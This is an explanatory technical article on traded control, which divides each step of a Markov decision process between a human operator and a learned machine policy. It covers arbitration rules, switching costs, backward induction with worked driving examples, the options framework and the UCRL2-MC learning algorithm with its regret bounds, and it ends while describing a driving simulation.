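# Traded control in Markov decision processes: dividing sequential decisions between a human operator and a learned policy

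## Traded control and Markov decision processes

In traded control, a human operator and a machine take turns at the same task, and at each step exactly one of them chooses the action. For example, some cars can drive themselves on a motorway and return control to the driver when the motorway ends. Aircraft with an autopilot and robot arms that a person can take over with a joystick work the same way. The arbitration rule determines who acts at each step. Full autonomy and manual control are the special cases in which the rule always selects the machine or always selects the human.

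Deciding who should drive at each step is hard because the steps are linked. A driver who takes over late has to start from wherever the software has left the car, and software that is excellent on the open road may be poor at the roadworks two kilometres on. A rule that compares the two drivers only on the present step will miss both problems. Researchers therefore describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions whose consequences carry over from one step to the next.

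### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of:

- a set of states s, each describing a situation, such as the car's lane, its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead;
- a set of actions a, such as braking or changing lane;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a horizon L, the number of steps in the task, or else a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a cost n steps away count only γⁿ as much.

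Most textbooks state the objective as maximising rewards, as does the formal definition in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the two formulations are otherwise the same.

"Markov" means that the statistics of the next state depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier (*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, 2026). Whether this holds depends largely on how the modeller defines the state. Position alone is a bad state for a car, since two cars at the same spot with different speeds will be in different places a second later. Position and speed together come much closer to meeting the condition.

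A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total cost to expect from state s at step t onwards, if the policy makes every choice:

V_t^π(s) = E[ c(s_t, a_t) + … + c(s_L, a_L) | s_t = s ]

Nobody has to add up whole journeys to find this number, because the values of neighbouring steps are tied together by the Bellman equation:

V_t^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}^π(s′) ]

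The expected cost from a state is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost from the next state. This value is zero after the last step, so we can compute it backwards from the end. Replacing the average over π with a minimum over actions gives the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach, and the best policy takes the minimising action in each state. In the discounted version, the step index disappears and γ multiplies the expected cost from the next state.

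In a made-up example of the equation, a car has two stretches of road left. Changing lane now costs 1 and staying costs nothing. If the car stays, there is a 0.3 chance that it will come up behind a stopped lorry, which costs 10 to get round; otherwise the last stretch is free. The value of the next state is therefore 10 with a lorry and 0 without one. Staying has an expected cost of 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and changing lane costs 1 + 0 = 1. The car should change lane, even though staying costs less on this step.

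The calculation relied on knowing the 0.3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that dynamic programming solves the Bellman equations directly when the model is known, and that reinforcement learning estimates values or policies from experience when it is not. In temporal-difference learning, the learner starts with arbitrary values, takes an action, observes the cost c and the next state s′, and moves its estimate for the previous state slightly towards c + γV(s′). Monte Carlo methods wait until the run ends and use the actual total cost. Both kinds of learner must sometimes try actions that look worse, to find out whether any are better. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these value-based methods from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy itself in the direction that improves results, and from model-based methods, which plan with a model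 of the environment. When the state is something like a camera image, a neural network replaces the table of values. In traded control, the learned policy becomes the machine's policy π_M.

### The human as a policy

To include the human and the machine in one calculation, the modeller must describe both in the same form. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020), which tests its approach on simulated semi-autonomous driving, gives every member of a team a policy. When the human has control in state s, the action is drawn at random from π_H(a | s); when the machine has control, it is drawn from π_M(a | s). The human need not be skilled or even sensible. π_H describes what the human tends to do, such as braking 70% of the time in a given state and swerving the other 30%. The modeller can estimate these probabilities by counting what the driver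 did on earlier visits to the same state.

In the lorry example, suppose the last stretch has the same cost whoever drives it. A driver who stays in lane 80% of the time has an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Software that changes lane 90% of the time has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The software should control this step unless the costs of putting it in charge and of switching to it total at least 1.4.

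One strong assumption behind π_H is that the human's choices depend only on the present state. Under this assumption, a driver who had a near miss a minute ago behaves exactly like one who did not, if the road looks the same. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, such as the number of seconds since the driver took over. But if that variable has ten possible values, the table has ten times as many rows to fill from the same amount of driving. Some information is also unavailable. For example, whether a driver turns left or right at a junction depends mostly on a destination that the car may not know.

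The other assumption is that π_H stays fixed, although people tire, learn and come to rely on the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) allows for an alert operator who steps in early and a fatigued or trusting one who defers for longer. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues explicitly assume that people do not change their policy because control has switched, but add that their results can be adapted to people who do, under some smoothness assumptions. Those assumptions may cover a driver who slowly grows more cautious, but it is harder to see how they cover one who picks up a phone as soon as the software takes over.

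### Trading and blending

A machine can also help without taking turns. Let a_H be the human's command at some step, a_M the machine's, and α the human's share. The executed action is

a = αa_H + (1 − α)a_M

In blended control α can take any value from 0 to 1. In traded control it can only be 0 or 1. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, a method for training robots from human corrections, set the two forms side by side and point out that the gate is a special case of the blend. (Their α is the machine's share, a common convention in robotics, so it equals 1 − α in the formula above.)

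Algebraically that is right, but trading and blending behave differently. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead, and the human steers ten degrees left while the machine steers ten degrees right. Under trading, whichever party has control at that step steers past the obstacle. A blend with α = 0.5 drives straight into it. Tossing a coin for control averages the probabilities of the two policies, while blending averages the commands themselves and can produce an action that neither party would ever choose. Blending also needs commands that can be averaged, such as speeds and steering angles, so it can't combine choices like "change lane" and "stay".

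Blending has an advantage at handover, when a traded system may jump from one command to a very different one. Smith and colleagues measured that jump at the start and end of each human correction and found transitions 57% smoother with blending than when the person took over completely. Both conditions used the same smoothing over time at the start of corrections, so the gain probably comes from the blending.

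Direct comparisons of task success are rarer. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people corrected a robot arm running a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Whenever the person touched the controls, the system applied one of three rules: complete takeover, an equal blend, or a blend that gave the human more weight the more the two commands disagreed in direction. With 13 people on a real arm, takeover succeeded in 77.4% of attempts, the disagreement-weighted blend in 67.2% and the equal blend in 64.3%. In simulation, with 14 people, the weighted blend succeeded in 75.0%, takeover in 65.5% and the equal blend in 44.0%. One simulated task needed sustained motion directly against the model's, and equal and opposite commands cancel in an equal blend (α = 0.5). *SAPS* tested whether each rule differed significantly from full autonomy and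 unaided joystick control, but didn't test the rules against each other, so the order among the three is only suggestive. The results still give some evidence against the idea that a finer-grained α must be better.

The weight can be learned. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the weight based on the state, a probability for each goal the person might have, and constraints such as nearby obstacles. Twelve people used it to steer a cursor to a target. The human's share of the blend averaged about 0.72 at the start of a movement, when the goal was unclear, and fell to about 0.26 as the system became more certain of the goal. The machine's actions came from an expert policy built to supply near-perfect paths, and few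 real tasks have such a policy available.

A driver can trade control of speed while sharing control of steering. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance on its own, together with a steering wheel on which the driver and the software both exert force. In the notation above, speed and steering each have their own α.

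### Where the terms come from

The distinction between shared and traded control goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on supervisory control of remotely operated underwater machines. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer-equipped machine, watches it work and occasionally steps in. De Winter and colleagues reproduce the original definitions, under which a human and a computer share control if they work on one task at the same time, and trade control if they "work on the same task at different times".

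Later writers have not always kept to the 1978 definitions. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) cites the 1978 report but reverses its definitions, calling control traded when the human and the automation are both active at once and shared when they alternate. This looks like a slip, since the review later writes shared control as a weighted sum of the two commands, which is the original sense. The review also classes adaptive cruise control as "task-level shared control", whereas de Winter and colleagues call it traded. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses "traded control" to mean that a person gives a robot mid-level commands to carry out. Because usage varies, it is safer to classify a paper by its formula and the values α can take than by the label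 it uses.

The periods of control meant by "different times" have also become much shorter since 1978. A supervisor of an underwater vehicle might hand over a whole job, such as removing a nut from a bolt. The system of Zhou and colleagues decides 15 to 20 times a second who is in control. An MDP can represent either, because the modeller chooses how long a step lasts.

### What an arbitration rule can use

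*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes arbitration as settling "who controls what and when". In traded control, the "what" is the whole action, and the arbitration rule μ outputs a controller d, either H for the human or M for the machine. The rule can use the task state, the machine's confidence, and the human's decision to step in. A modeller could combine these inputs into one large state, but they come from different sources and fail in different ways.

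Emergency braking in cars assigns control based on the state. When a collision is imminent, the software takes the brakes, whatever the driver is doing. De Winter and colleagues list other possible triggers, including the car's location and signs of driver distraction. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use a rule that also depends on who held control at the previous step, d_t = μ_t(s_t, d_{t−1}), because the state alone doesn't determine whether a choice would mean a switch.

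Confidence is the older trigger in robotics. According to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), early systems switched between manual and autonomous modes, often according to how sure the machine was of the person's intent. A machine can also be unsure of its own competence, which Smith and colleagues estimate by measuring how far the present observation lies from those in the training data. In *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020) trace a long-standing contradiction among hand-made blending rules to the difference between these two kinds of confidence. As a robot hand approaches an object, the machine becomes surer which object the person wants, but its errors of sensing and movement become more likely to spoil the grasp. Designers who focused on the goal therefore gave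 the machine more control close to the target, while those who focused on the grasp gave it less. Designers of a traded rule that hands over control below some level of confidence must also decide which kind of confidence to use.

A human may step in by pressing a button, tugging the wheel or pushing a joystick. In the takeover rule of Zhou and colleagues, any command above a tiny threshold gives the person control of the arm, and letting go returns it to the machine. The designer of such a rule can at best predict when the handover will happen. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, therefore model the override as a random event that the human can always trigger. How well an override works depends on whether the person notices the trouble in time.

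## The human and the machine as one combined decision process

Once the human and the machine each have a policy, it remains to decide which of them should act at each step. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues treat this choice as an MDP of its own, in which the arbitration rule μ is the policy and the human and the machine are both part of the environment. The methods that solve ordinary MDPs then also find the best arbitration rule.

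### Building the combined process

The construction starts from the task's MDP. The combined state is the pair (s, d⁻), where d⁻ is the controller at the previous step. The state includes d⁻ because s alone doesn't show whether a choice of controller would be a handover.

The task part of the state may need some memory too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who supervises an AI agent on a long project, such as writing software. One mistake by the agent can lead to others. In two sets of recorded agent runs, a model that used past errors predicted later errors better than a matched model that did not. The paper's controller therefore bases its decisions on the project's quality and a tally of recent errors that fades over time.

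The action in the combined process is the choice of controller d, either H or M. Steering and braking are no longer choices, because they follow from whoever is in charge. The transition probabilities are therefore an average over that controller's policy:

p(s′ | s, d) = Σ_a π_d(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The driver from earlier brakes 70% of the time in some state and swerves the other 30%. If braking leads to a safe gap with probability 0.95 and swerving with probability 0.6, putting this driver in charge leads to a safe gap with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845. The other component of the next state is d, since whoever acts now will be the previous controller at the next step.

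The cost of a step has three parts:

c(s, d⁻, d) = Σ_a π_d(a | s) · c_e(s, a) + c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻)

The cost of each step is the sum of the environment cost (averaged over the actions the controller might take), the control cost and the switching cost. The best rule μ minimises the expected total cost over all L steps.

The combined process has twice as many states as the task but only two actions, regardless of how many actions the drivers have. The same construction works for three or more controllers. The rule μ can only select which driver acts, so even the best μ performs poorly where every driver does.

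### Control cost and switching cost

For a human, the control cost represents things like wages, fatigue and other work left undone. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, the published version of the same work, explain why switching needs a separate cost. If two patterns of control perform equally well and use the same amount of human time, the one with fewer handovers is better, because each handover adds to the person's mental load. The control cost doesn't capture this difference, since it is the same for five one-minute turns as for one five-minute turn.

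Yan and colleagues also separate the running cost, which depends on who is doing the work, from the cost of each handover. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, the human and the machine have different takeover costs, and both can vary with the state. A designer could use this to set a higher cost for a takeover at motorway speed than for one in a car park.

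Balazadeh and colleagues note that all three costs depend on the application, so the theory doesn't supply their values. The designer has to decide, for example, how many minutes of an operator's attention would be justified to avoid a scraped bumper. It may be easier to start with a limit on human hours. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), which studies switching among the skills of a single learning program, starts with a cap on the total cost of switching, then replaces the cap with a penalty for each switch, subtracted from the reward. A designer could treat a cap on human hours the same way and raise the control cost until the hours fit.

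Handovers can also do harm if people drive worse just after taking the wheel. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) include no switching cost in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*. They account for this harm by continuing to train while the two drivers are switching, so that the data include any change in the human's policy. Balazadeh and colleagues can let a controller's policy depend on who held control before, but this covers only the first step after a handover. If a driver needs ten steps to regain a sense of the traffic, the state would again have to include the time since the takeover. A modeller who builds the clumsy first seconds into π_H should leave them out of c_x to avoid counting them twice.

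### Solving for the rule by backward induction

Let q_t(s, d) be the expected cost from step t onwards if controller d takes this step and the best rule applies afterwards, leaving out any switching cost at step t itself. Then

q_t(s, d) = c_c(d) + Σ_a π_d(a | s) · [ c_e(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′, d) ]

V_t(s, d⁻) = min over d of [ q_t(s, d) + c_x(d, d⁻) ]

As with the ordinary Bellman equation, the calculation uses backward induction, working back from the last step, but now for every pair (s, d⁻). The controller that gives the minimum is μ_t(s, d⁻). Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues show that this procedure finds the optimal rule directly when the human's policy is known. When that policy is unknown, their algorithm has to learn about the drivers as they drive.

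Because q doesn't depend on the previous controller, if a handover costs x in either direction, control should change hands only when the other controller's q is lower by more than x. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat with separate temperatures for turning on and off also uses it to avoid frequent switching.

V_t(s, H) and V_t(s, M) therefore differ by at most x, because from either starting controller the team can switch, incur a penalty of x, and continue as if it had started the step with the other.

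The calculation is quick for a task with a few thousand states. It becomes impractical when the state has many continuous dimensions, because the designer must divide each dimension into a grid or approximate the values. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* avoids the grid for systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current one and all costs are quadratic. Each controller's value function then stays quadratic, so the backward pass only has to update two matrices. The human keeps control unless the machine's expected future cost is lower by more than the two takeover costs combined.

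The conditions in that solution are matrix comparisons that do not involve the state, so the rule depends only on the time step and the current controller. That may suit the paper's test case, a small drone holding its altitude, but it would be no use on a road that becomes busy at random.

### A road that is clear or busy

Such a road makes a good worked example, with invented numbers. From one step to the next it stays clear or stays busy with probability 0.9, whatever the driver does. A careful action costs nothing and a careless one costs 10. The machine is never careless on a clear road but is careless 60% of the time on a busy one. The human is careless 10% of the time on a clear road and 20% on a busy one. Human control costs 0.5 a step, and machine control is free. Averaging over the actions gives these costs per step:

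| | Clear road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, environment cost | 0 | 6 |
| Human, environment cost | 1 | 2 |
| Human, including control cost | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the long run the road is clear half the time. Full autonomy costs (0 + 6)/2 = 3 a step on average, and manual control costs (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2. If the machine drives when the road is clear and the human drives when it is busy, the driving and the human's time cost (0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25 a step. The road changes on one step in ten, and each change requires a handover, which costs x, so the total is 1.25 + 0.1x. Trading control costs less than manual control when x is below 7.5.

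That limit can also be checked from the average length of a clear spell, which is ten steps. Letting the machine drive through the spell saves 1.5 per step, or 15 in total, but requires one handover at the start and another at the end. The saving exceeds the cost of the two handovers if each costs less than 7.5.

Now suppose that the road keeps its condition from one step to the next only half the time. The drivers are as good as before and the road is busy just as often, but a clear spell lasts only two steps on average. The machine therefore saves 3 per spell, and the limit on x falls to 1.5. Trading control is justified only if the two drivers have different strengths and the situations that suit each of them last long enough for the savings to outweigh the handovers.

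The long-run averages compare fixed rules. Backward induction finds the best rule for a journey of a given length, here with x = 2. At the last step only immediate costs count. On a clear road with the human in charge, keeping the human costs 1.5. Handing over costs nothing for the driving and 2 for the switch. The human should stay. On a busy road with the machine in charge, keeping the machine costs 6 and bringing in the human costs 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the human should take over. The values at the last step are:

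- V(clear, M) = 0
- V(clear, H) = 1.5
- V(busy, M) = 4.5
- V(busy, H) = 2.5

One step earlier, on a clear road with the human in charge, the two choices cost:

- keep the human: 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.1
- hand back to the machine: 2 + 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.45

The best choice has changed, although the road, the drivers and the person in charge are the same. The machine saves 1.5 on this step and will probably save another 1.5 on the next. Together these savings outweigh the handover, even with the one-in-ten chance that the road turns busy and the human has to take over again.

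Repeating the calculation one step further back gives the table below. The number of steps left includes the current one, and the q values exclude any switching cost at that step.

| Steps left | Road | q for the machine | q for the human | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0 | 1.5 | whoever has control |
| 1 | busy | 6 | 2.5 | human |
| 2 | clear | 0.45 | 3.1 | machine |
| 2 | busy | 10.05 | 4.9 | human |
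| 3 | clear | 1.10 | 4.20 | machine |
| 3 | busy | 12.26 | 7.16 | human |

With three or more steps left, the gap between the two q values stays at 3.1 on a clear road and 5.1 on a busy one. Both gaps are above 2, so the same rule applies at all of these steps, however long the journey is.

A rule that compares only the costs of the present step performs badly here. It puts the human in charge at the first busy stretch, because doing so costs 4.5 and leaving the machine in charge costs 6. It then never returns control to the machine, because on every clear step keeping the human costs 1.5 and a handover costs 2. Its long-run average cost is 2 a step, the same as manual control, compared with 1.45 for the forward-looking rule. With x = 5, the short-sighted rule never hands over control. If the machine starts the journey, it drives every step at an average cost of 3, although trading control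 would average 1.75.

The larger the handover penalty x, the more steps must remain for a handover to be worthwhile. With x = 5, the human on a clear road should hand control back to the machine only if at least six steps remain. With x = 8, handing back is never worthwhile, so once the human has control, manual control is best for the rest of the journey.

The example also shows that a budget for human control cannot always be replaced by a control cost. With x fixed at 2, the best long-run rule keeps the human in charge half the time as the human's control cost rises from 0.5 to 3.6. Above 3.6, full autonomy has a lower long-run cost, and the human never drives. No control cost therefore puts the human in charge 30% of the time. An employer who wants that share would have to mix the two rules, using one on some journeys and the other on the rest.

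### Recording the action in a two-layer process

The combined process averages over the driver's action. This does no harm in planning, when the policies and transition probabilities are already known, but it wastes information in learning, because the action can usually be observed.

Balazadeh and colleagues therefore split each step into two layers. In the switching layer, the rule selects d based on (s, d⁻), the team incurs the control cost and any switching cost, and the process moves to a middle state (s, a) with probability π_d(a | s). In the action layer, the team incurs the environment cost c_e(s, a), and the task moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The next combined state is (s′, d). Total costs and the best rule are the same as before, but the learner now estimates separately how each driver behaves and how the environment responds to each action.

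Suppose in some state the machine has steered left 40 times and the human 10 times. In the single-layer process, the learner estimates where the car ends up under each driver separately, so only 10 of these left turns count toward the estimate for the human. In the two-layer process, all 50 go into one estimate of what happens after steering left.

The separation is most useful when the driver or the software changes. If a new person starts driving the car, the learner needs a new π_H but can keep everything it has learned about the road. In the simulated driving task of Balazadeh and colleagues, with nearly 1,900 states and three actions, that means learning three probabilities for each state. A single-layer learner would have to relearn, for each state, the probability of every possible next state with the new person driving. Similarly, a software update makes only π_M out of date. Balazadeh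 and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that collects data from millions of drivers and wants a personal arbitration rule for each one.

The gain is less clear with a single pair of drivers. There are three actions and two drivers, so there are more state–action pairs to learn about than state–driver pairs. In the simulations with one team, the two-layer method did about as well as a standard algorithm.

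Pooling the data also assumes that what happens next on the road depends on the action and not on whether the driver or the software took it. Whether this holds depends on how finely the modeller defines the actions. If "brake" covers both gentle slowing by the software and hard braking by a startled driver, the pooled estimate will be wrong for both.

### Controllers as interruptible options

Reinforcement learning already had a theory of switching among ready-made controllers. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action that can last many steps. Each option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of their examples, "open the door", can start wherever there is a door and ends when the door is open. A higher-level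 policy picks an option and, when that option ends, picks the next.

Straitouri and colleagues describe each driver's policy, human or machine, as the policy of one option, and the arbitration rule as the higher-level policy that picks between the options. An option stops as soon as it is no longer the best choice, so a separate termination condition is unnecessary. The pair (s, d⁻) corresponds to the pair of state and currently running option that Harb and colleagues use because the state alone doesn't determine what will happen next.

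Traded control and options match mathematically, but Balazadeh and colleagues caution that they differ in purpose. An option is usually a skill for part of a task, and much of the research on options is about learning good ones. In traded control, the human and the machine can each be trying to do the whole task, and the designer can't train the human's policy.

The options literature includes a proof that it helps to keep reconsidering. Sutton, Precup and Singh take any policy over options and let an option stop early wherever continuing it has a worse expected outcome than choosing again. The new policy is never worse than the original, and it is strictly better from any state where such an interruption might occur. In their example, a traveller crosses an open space using controllers that each head for a landmark. Going all the way to each landmark takes 600 steps, while interrupting the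 controllers lets the traveller cut corners and finish in 474. The best possible route takes 425, which illustrates the limit mentioned earlier, that even the best switching between given controllers may do worse than choosing every action freely.

The gain is larger on the clear-or-busy road. If handovers add no cost but whoever takes control must keep it for ten steps, choosing the better driver at the start of each turn gives an average cost of about 1.94 per step, barely less than manual control. Choosing again at every step lowers the average to 1.25. The proof in the 1999 paper is for discounted rewards and for tasks that end. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption to long-run averages like these.

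Planning with long turns can still save computation. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues planned flights for an aircraft that had to observe several sites in changing weather. The full problem had about 24 billion combinations of state and action. Planning only with options that flew all the way to a site cut this to under a million. They then used the resulting values to decide when to interrupt an option, which did significantly better than flying each one to its end. A designer of traded control with too many states for exact backward induction could try the same approach, planning with long turns and then checking at every step whether to end the current one early. The values would have to include the switching cost, or the checks would produce too many handovers.

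Harb and colleagues show that, with a fixed penalty η for ending an option, the current option continues unless the alternative is better by more than η. Spread over the length of the turn, the penalty comes to (1 − γκ)η per step, where κ is the probability that the option continues at each step and γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.9 and no discounting, this is 0.1η, the same as the 0.1x in the road example.

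In that line of research, the switching cost is often a training aid. Without it, a program that learns its own options tends to end up with options that last a single step. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, point out that a fixed cost needs careful tuning, because the program still switches constantly if the cost is too low and misses useful switches if it is too high. They replace it with a learned cost that depends on how much better the current option is than the next best one. In a simulated pinball task whose target moved halfway through training, their program succeeded in 52% of the first ten attempts after the move, compared with 18% with a fixed cost. They also show that a program that chose its own switching cost solely to maximize its total score would set it to zero.

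Designers of traded control should be wary of borrowing this method. In traded control, the switching cost represents a real burden on the operator, which doesn't shrink when the machine becomes the better driver. A switching cost tuned to speed up learning may well produce a rule with more handovers than the operator can manage.

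## Learning who should act when the policies are unknown

Backward induction takes π_H, π_M and the transition probabilities as inputs. A car maker doesn't know how the next buyer drives, and may have only a rough idea of how its own software performs on roads where it hasn't been tested. The system then has to learn the arbitration rule from experience while the car is in use.

Balazadeh and colleagues divide this experience into K journeys of L steps each, for T = KL steps in total. The designer fixes the costs in advance. Before journey k, the learning algorithm uses the data so far to choose a rule μ^k, which it follows for the whole journey.

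### Regret and optimism

Regret is the extra cost that the learner has accumulated compared with the best arbitration rule μ*:

R(T) = Σ_k ( E[cost of journey k under μ^k] − E[cost of journey k under μ*] )

Zero regret is compatible with bad driving if the human and the machine both drive badly.

Any learner has some regret early on, so learners are compared by how fast their total regret grows with the number of steps, T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per step stays constant, but if it grows more slowly (sublinearly), that average tends to zero. When regret is proportional to √T, for instance, taking four times as many steps doubles the total and halves the average.

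*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies when to pass a language model's answers to busy human experts, proves that regret also equals the expected sum, over all steps, of how much the long-run cost of the chosen option exceeds that of the best one. On the clear-or-busy road with x = 2, suppose the machine is in charge on a busy stretch with three steps left. Leaving it in charge has an expected cost of 12.26, while bringing in the human has an expected cost of 7.16 + 2 = 9.16, so leaving it there adds 3.1 to the regret. The present step accounts for 1.5 of this, because the immediate cost is 6 with the machine and 4.5 with the human, and later steps account for the other 1.6.

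A learner that estimates everything from the data and always follows whichever rule looks best can make a permanent mistake. Suppose the human is careless on the first two busy steps, which has a 4% chance on that road. The estimated cost of human driving there is then 10 a step, against 6 for the machine, so the machine keeps control. Because the human never drives on a busy road again, no new data can correct the estimate.

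Optimism in the face of uncertainty avoids this problem. The learner considers every description of the drivers and the road that is still consistent with the data, and picks the rule with the lowest cost under the most favourable one. Following that rule either works well, because the description is right, or produces data showing that the description is wrong.

### How UCRL2-MC works

The algorithm of Balazadeh and colleagues, UCRL2-MC, extends UCRL2, a general-purpose learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. "MC" stands for "multiple confidence sets". A confidence set contains the probabilities that are still plausible given the data. For each state and driver, UCRL2 keeps one such set for where the car ends up. UCRL2-MC follows the two-layer process and keeps separate sets for what each driver does and for how the environment responds. Each journey involves four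 steps:

1. Count how often each driver d has acted in state s, N(s, d), and how often d chose action a there, N(s, d, a). Count also how often action a in state s led to s′, whoever was driving. Dividing the counts gives estimates such as π̂_d(a | s) = N(s, d, a) / N(s, d). Where there are no data, all outcomes count as equally likely.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing every distribution whose probabilities differ from it by at most β in total.
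3. Solve for the rule μ^k, using the most favourable distributions in those sets.
4. Make the journey under μ^k, recording who acted, what they did and what followed.

For driver d in state s, the radius of the set is

β = √( 2 ln( ((k − 1)L)⁷ · |S| · |D| · 2^(|A|+1) / δ ) / N(s, d) )

where |S|, |D| and |A| are the numbers of states, drivers and actions, and δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The formula for the environment has |A| in place of |D|, |S| in place of the |A| in the exponent, and the count of action a in state s in place of N(s, d).

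The third step is backward induction with two extra minimisations:

v_t(s, d⁻) = min over d of [ c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻) + min over π_d of Σ_a π_d(a | s) · ( c_e(s, a) + min over p of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d) ) ]

The extra minimisations are quick to compute. The algorithm ranks the outcomes by cost, adds up to β/2 to the probability of the lowest-cost outcome, and removes the same amount from those with the highest cost. It can do this separately for each state and step because the confidence sets don't constrain one another.

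In the example of the unlucky human, suppose the machine has driven 200 busy steps and its radius is 0.3. The favourable description lowers its rate of carelessness from 60% to 45%, and its cost from 6 to 4.5. The human has driven only two busy steps, so the human's radius is ten times as large, at 3. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the set still contains a human who is never careless. This imagined human costs 2.5, made up of 0.5 for the human's time and 2 for the handover. That is less than the machine's 4.5, so the learner lets the real human drive again.

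If the human were careless on every busy step, the learner would need about 30 steps to detect this and hand control back, leaving aside the effects on later steps. The same delay keeps the learner from rejecting a good driver after two mistakes.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2-MC satisfies

R(T) ≤ ρ₁L √( |A||S||D| T ln(|S||D|T/δ) ) + ρ₂L|S| √( |A| T ln(|S||A|T/δ) )

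where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants. The term with ρ₁ comes from learning about the drivers and the one with ρ₂ from learning about the environment. The environment term is usually much larger, because |S| stands outside the square root. Regret is sublinear, since T appears only under square roots and in logarithms.

For one team, this is no improvement on UCRL2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is L|S|√(|A|T) for UCRL2-MC and L|S|√(|D|T) for UCRL2, so UCRL2-MC has the higher bound whenever there are more actions than drivers. In the 2020 version, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues concluded that UCRL2-MC "achieves higher regret". In the published version, they say only that it may, which is right because both formulas are upper bounds.

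The bounds are also extremely loose. The proof scales costs to at most 1 per step, so regret can never exceed T. With the proof's constants (13 and 12), the sizes used in the driving simulation (10 steps, 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers) and δ = 0.05, the guarantee falls below T only after about 7 trillion steps. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the long run, but gives no useful limit for the lifetime of a car.

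The case for UCRL2-MC is stronger when N teams, each with its own human, drive in similar surroundings and pool their data on the environment. Again without constants and logarithms, the bounds on the total regret of all teams are:

- UCRL2-MC: L|S|√(|A|NT) + NL√(|A||S||D|T)
- UCRL2: NL|S|√(|D|T)

T is now the number of steps per team. Dividing the bound by N gives an environment term that shrinks as more teams join and a driver term that stays the same, because the algorithm can't learn one person's habits by observing another's. With the sizes above, the bound for UCRL2-MC is about 43% of UCRL2's with ten teams and 16% with a hundred.

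UCRL2 is an old baseline, though. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives the best worst-case rate that any general-purpose algorithm can achieve, and describes an algorithm that achieves it apart from a term that doesn't grow with the number of journeys. For the choice between drivers, this rate is L√(|S||D|T) per team, which is lower than UCRL2's bound by a factor of √|S|, or about 43 in the driving example. It is also lower than the driver term of UCRL2-MC, which sharing does not reduce. The theory therefore shows that sharing improves on UCRL2, but not that it improves on the best general-purpose method.

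### The driving simulation

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated road with three lanes. At each step the car moves forward one row and can go left, straight on or right. The penalty is 0 for landing on clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. Traffic is absent, light or heavy, and changes on 1% or 2% of rows. With no traffic, 70% of cells are clear and none contains a car. In heavy traffic, half are clear and a fifth contain cars. Drivers see the traffic level, the present cell and the three cells they could move into.

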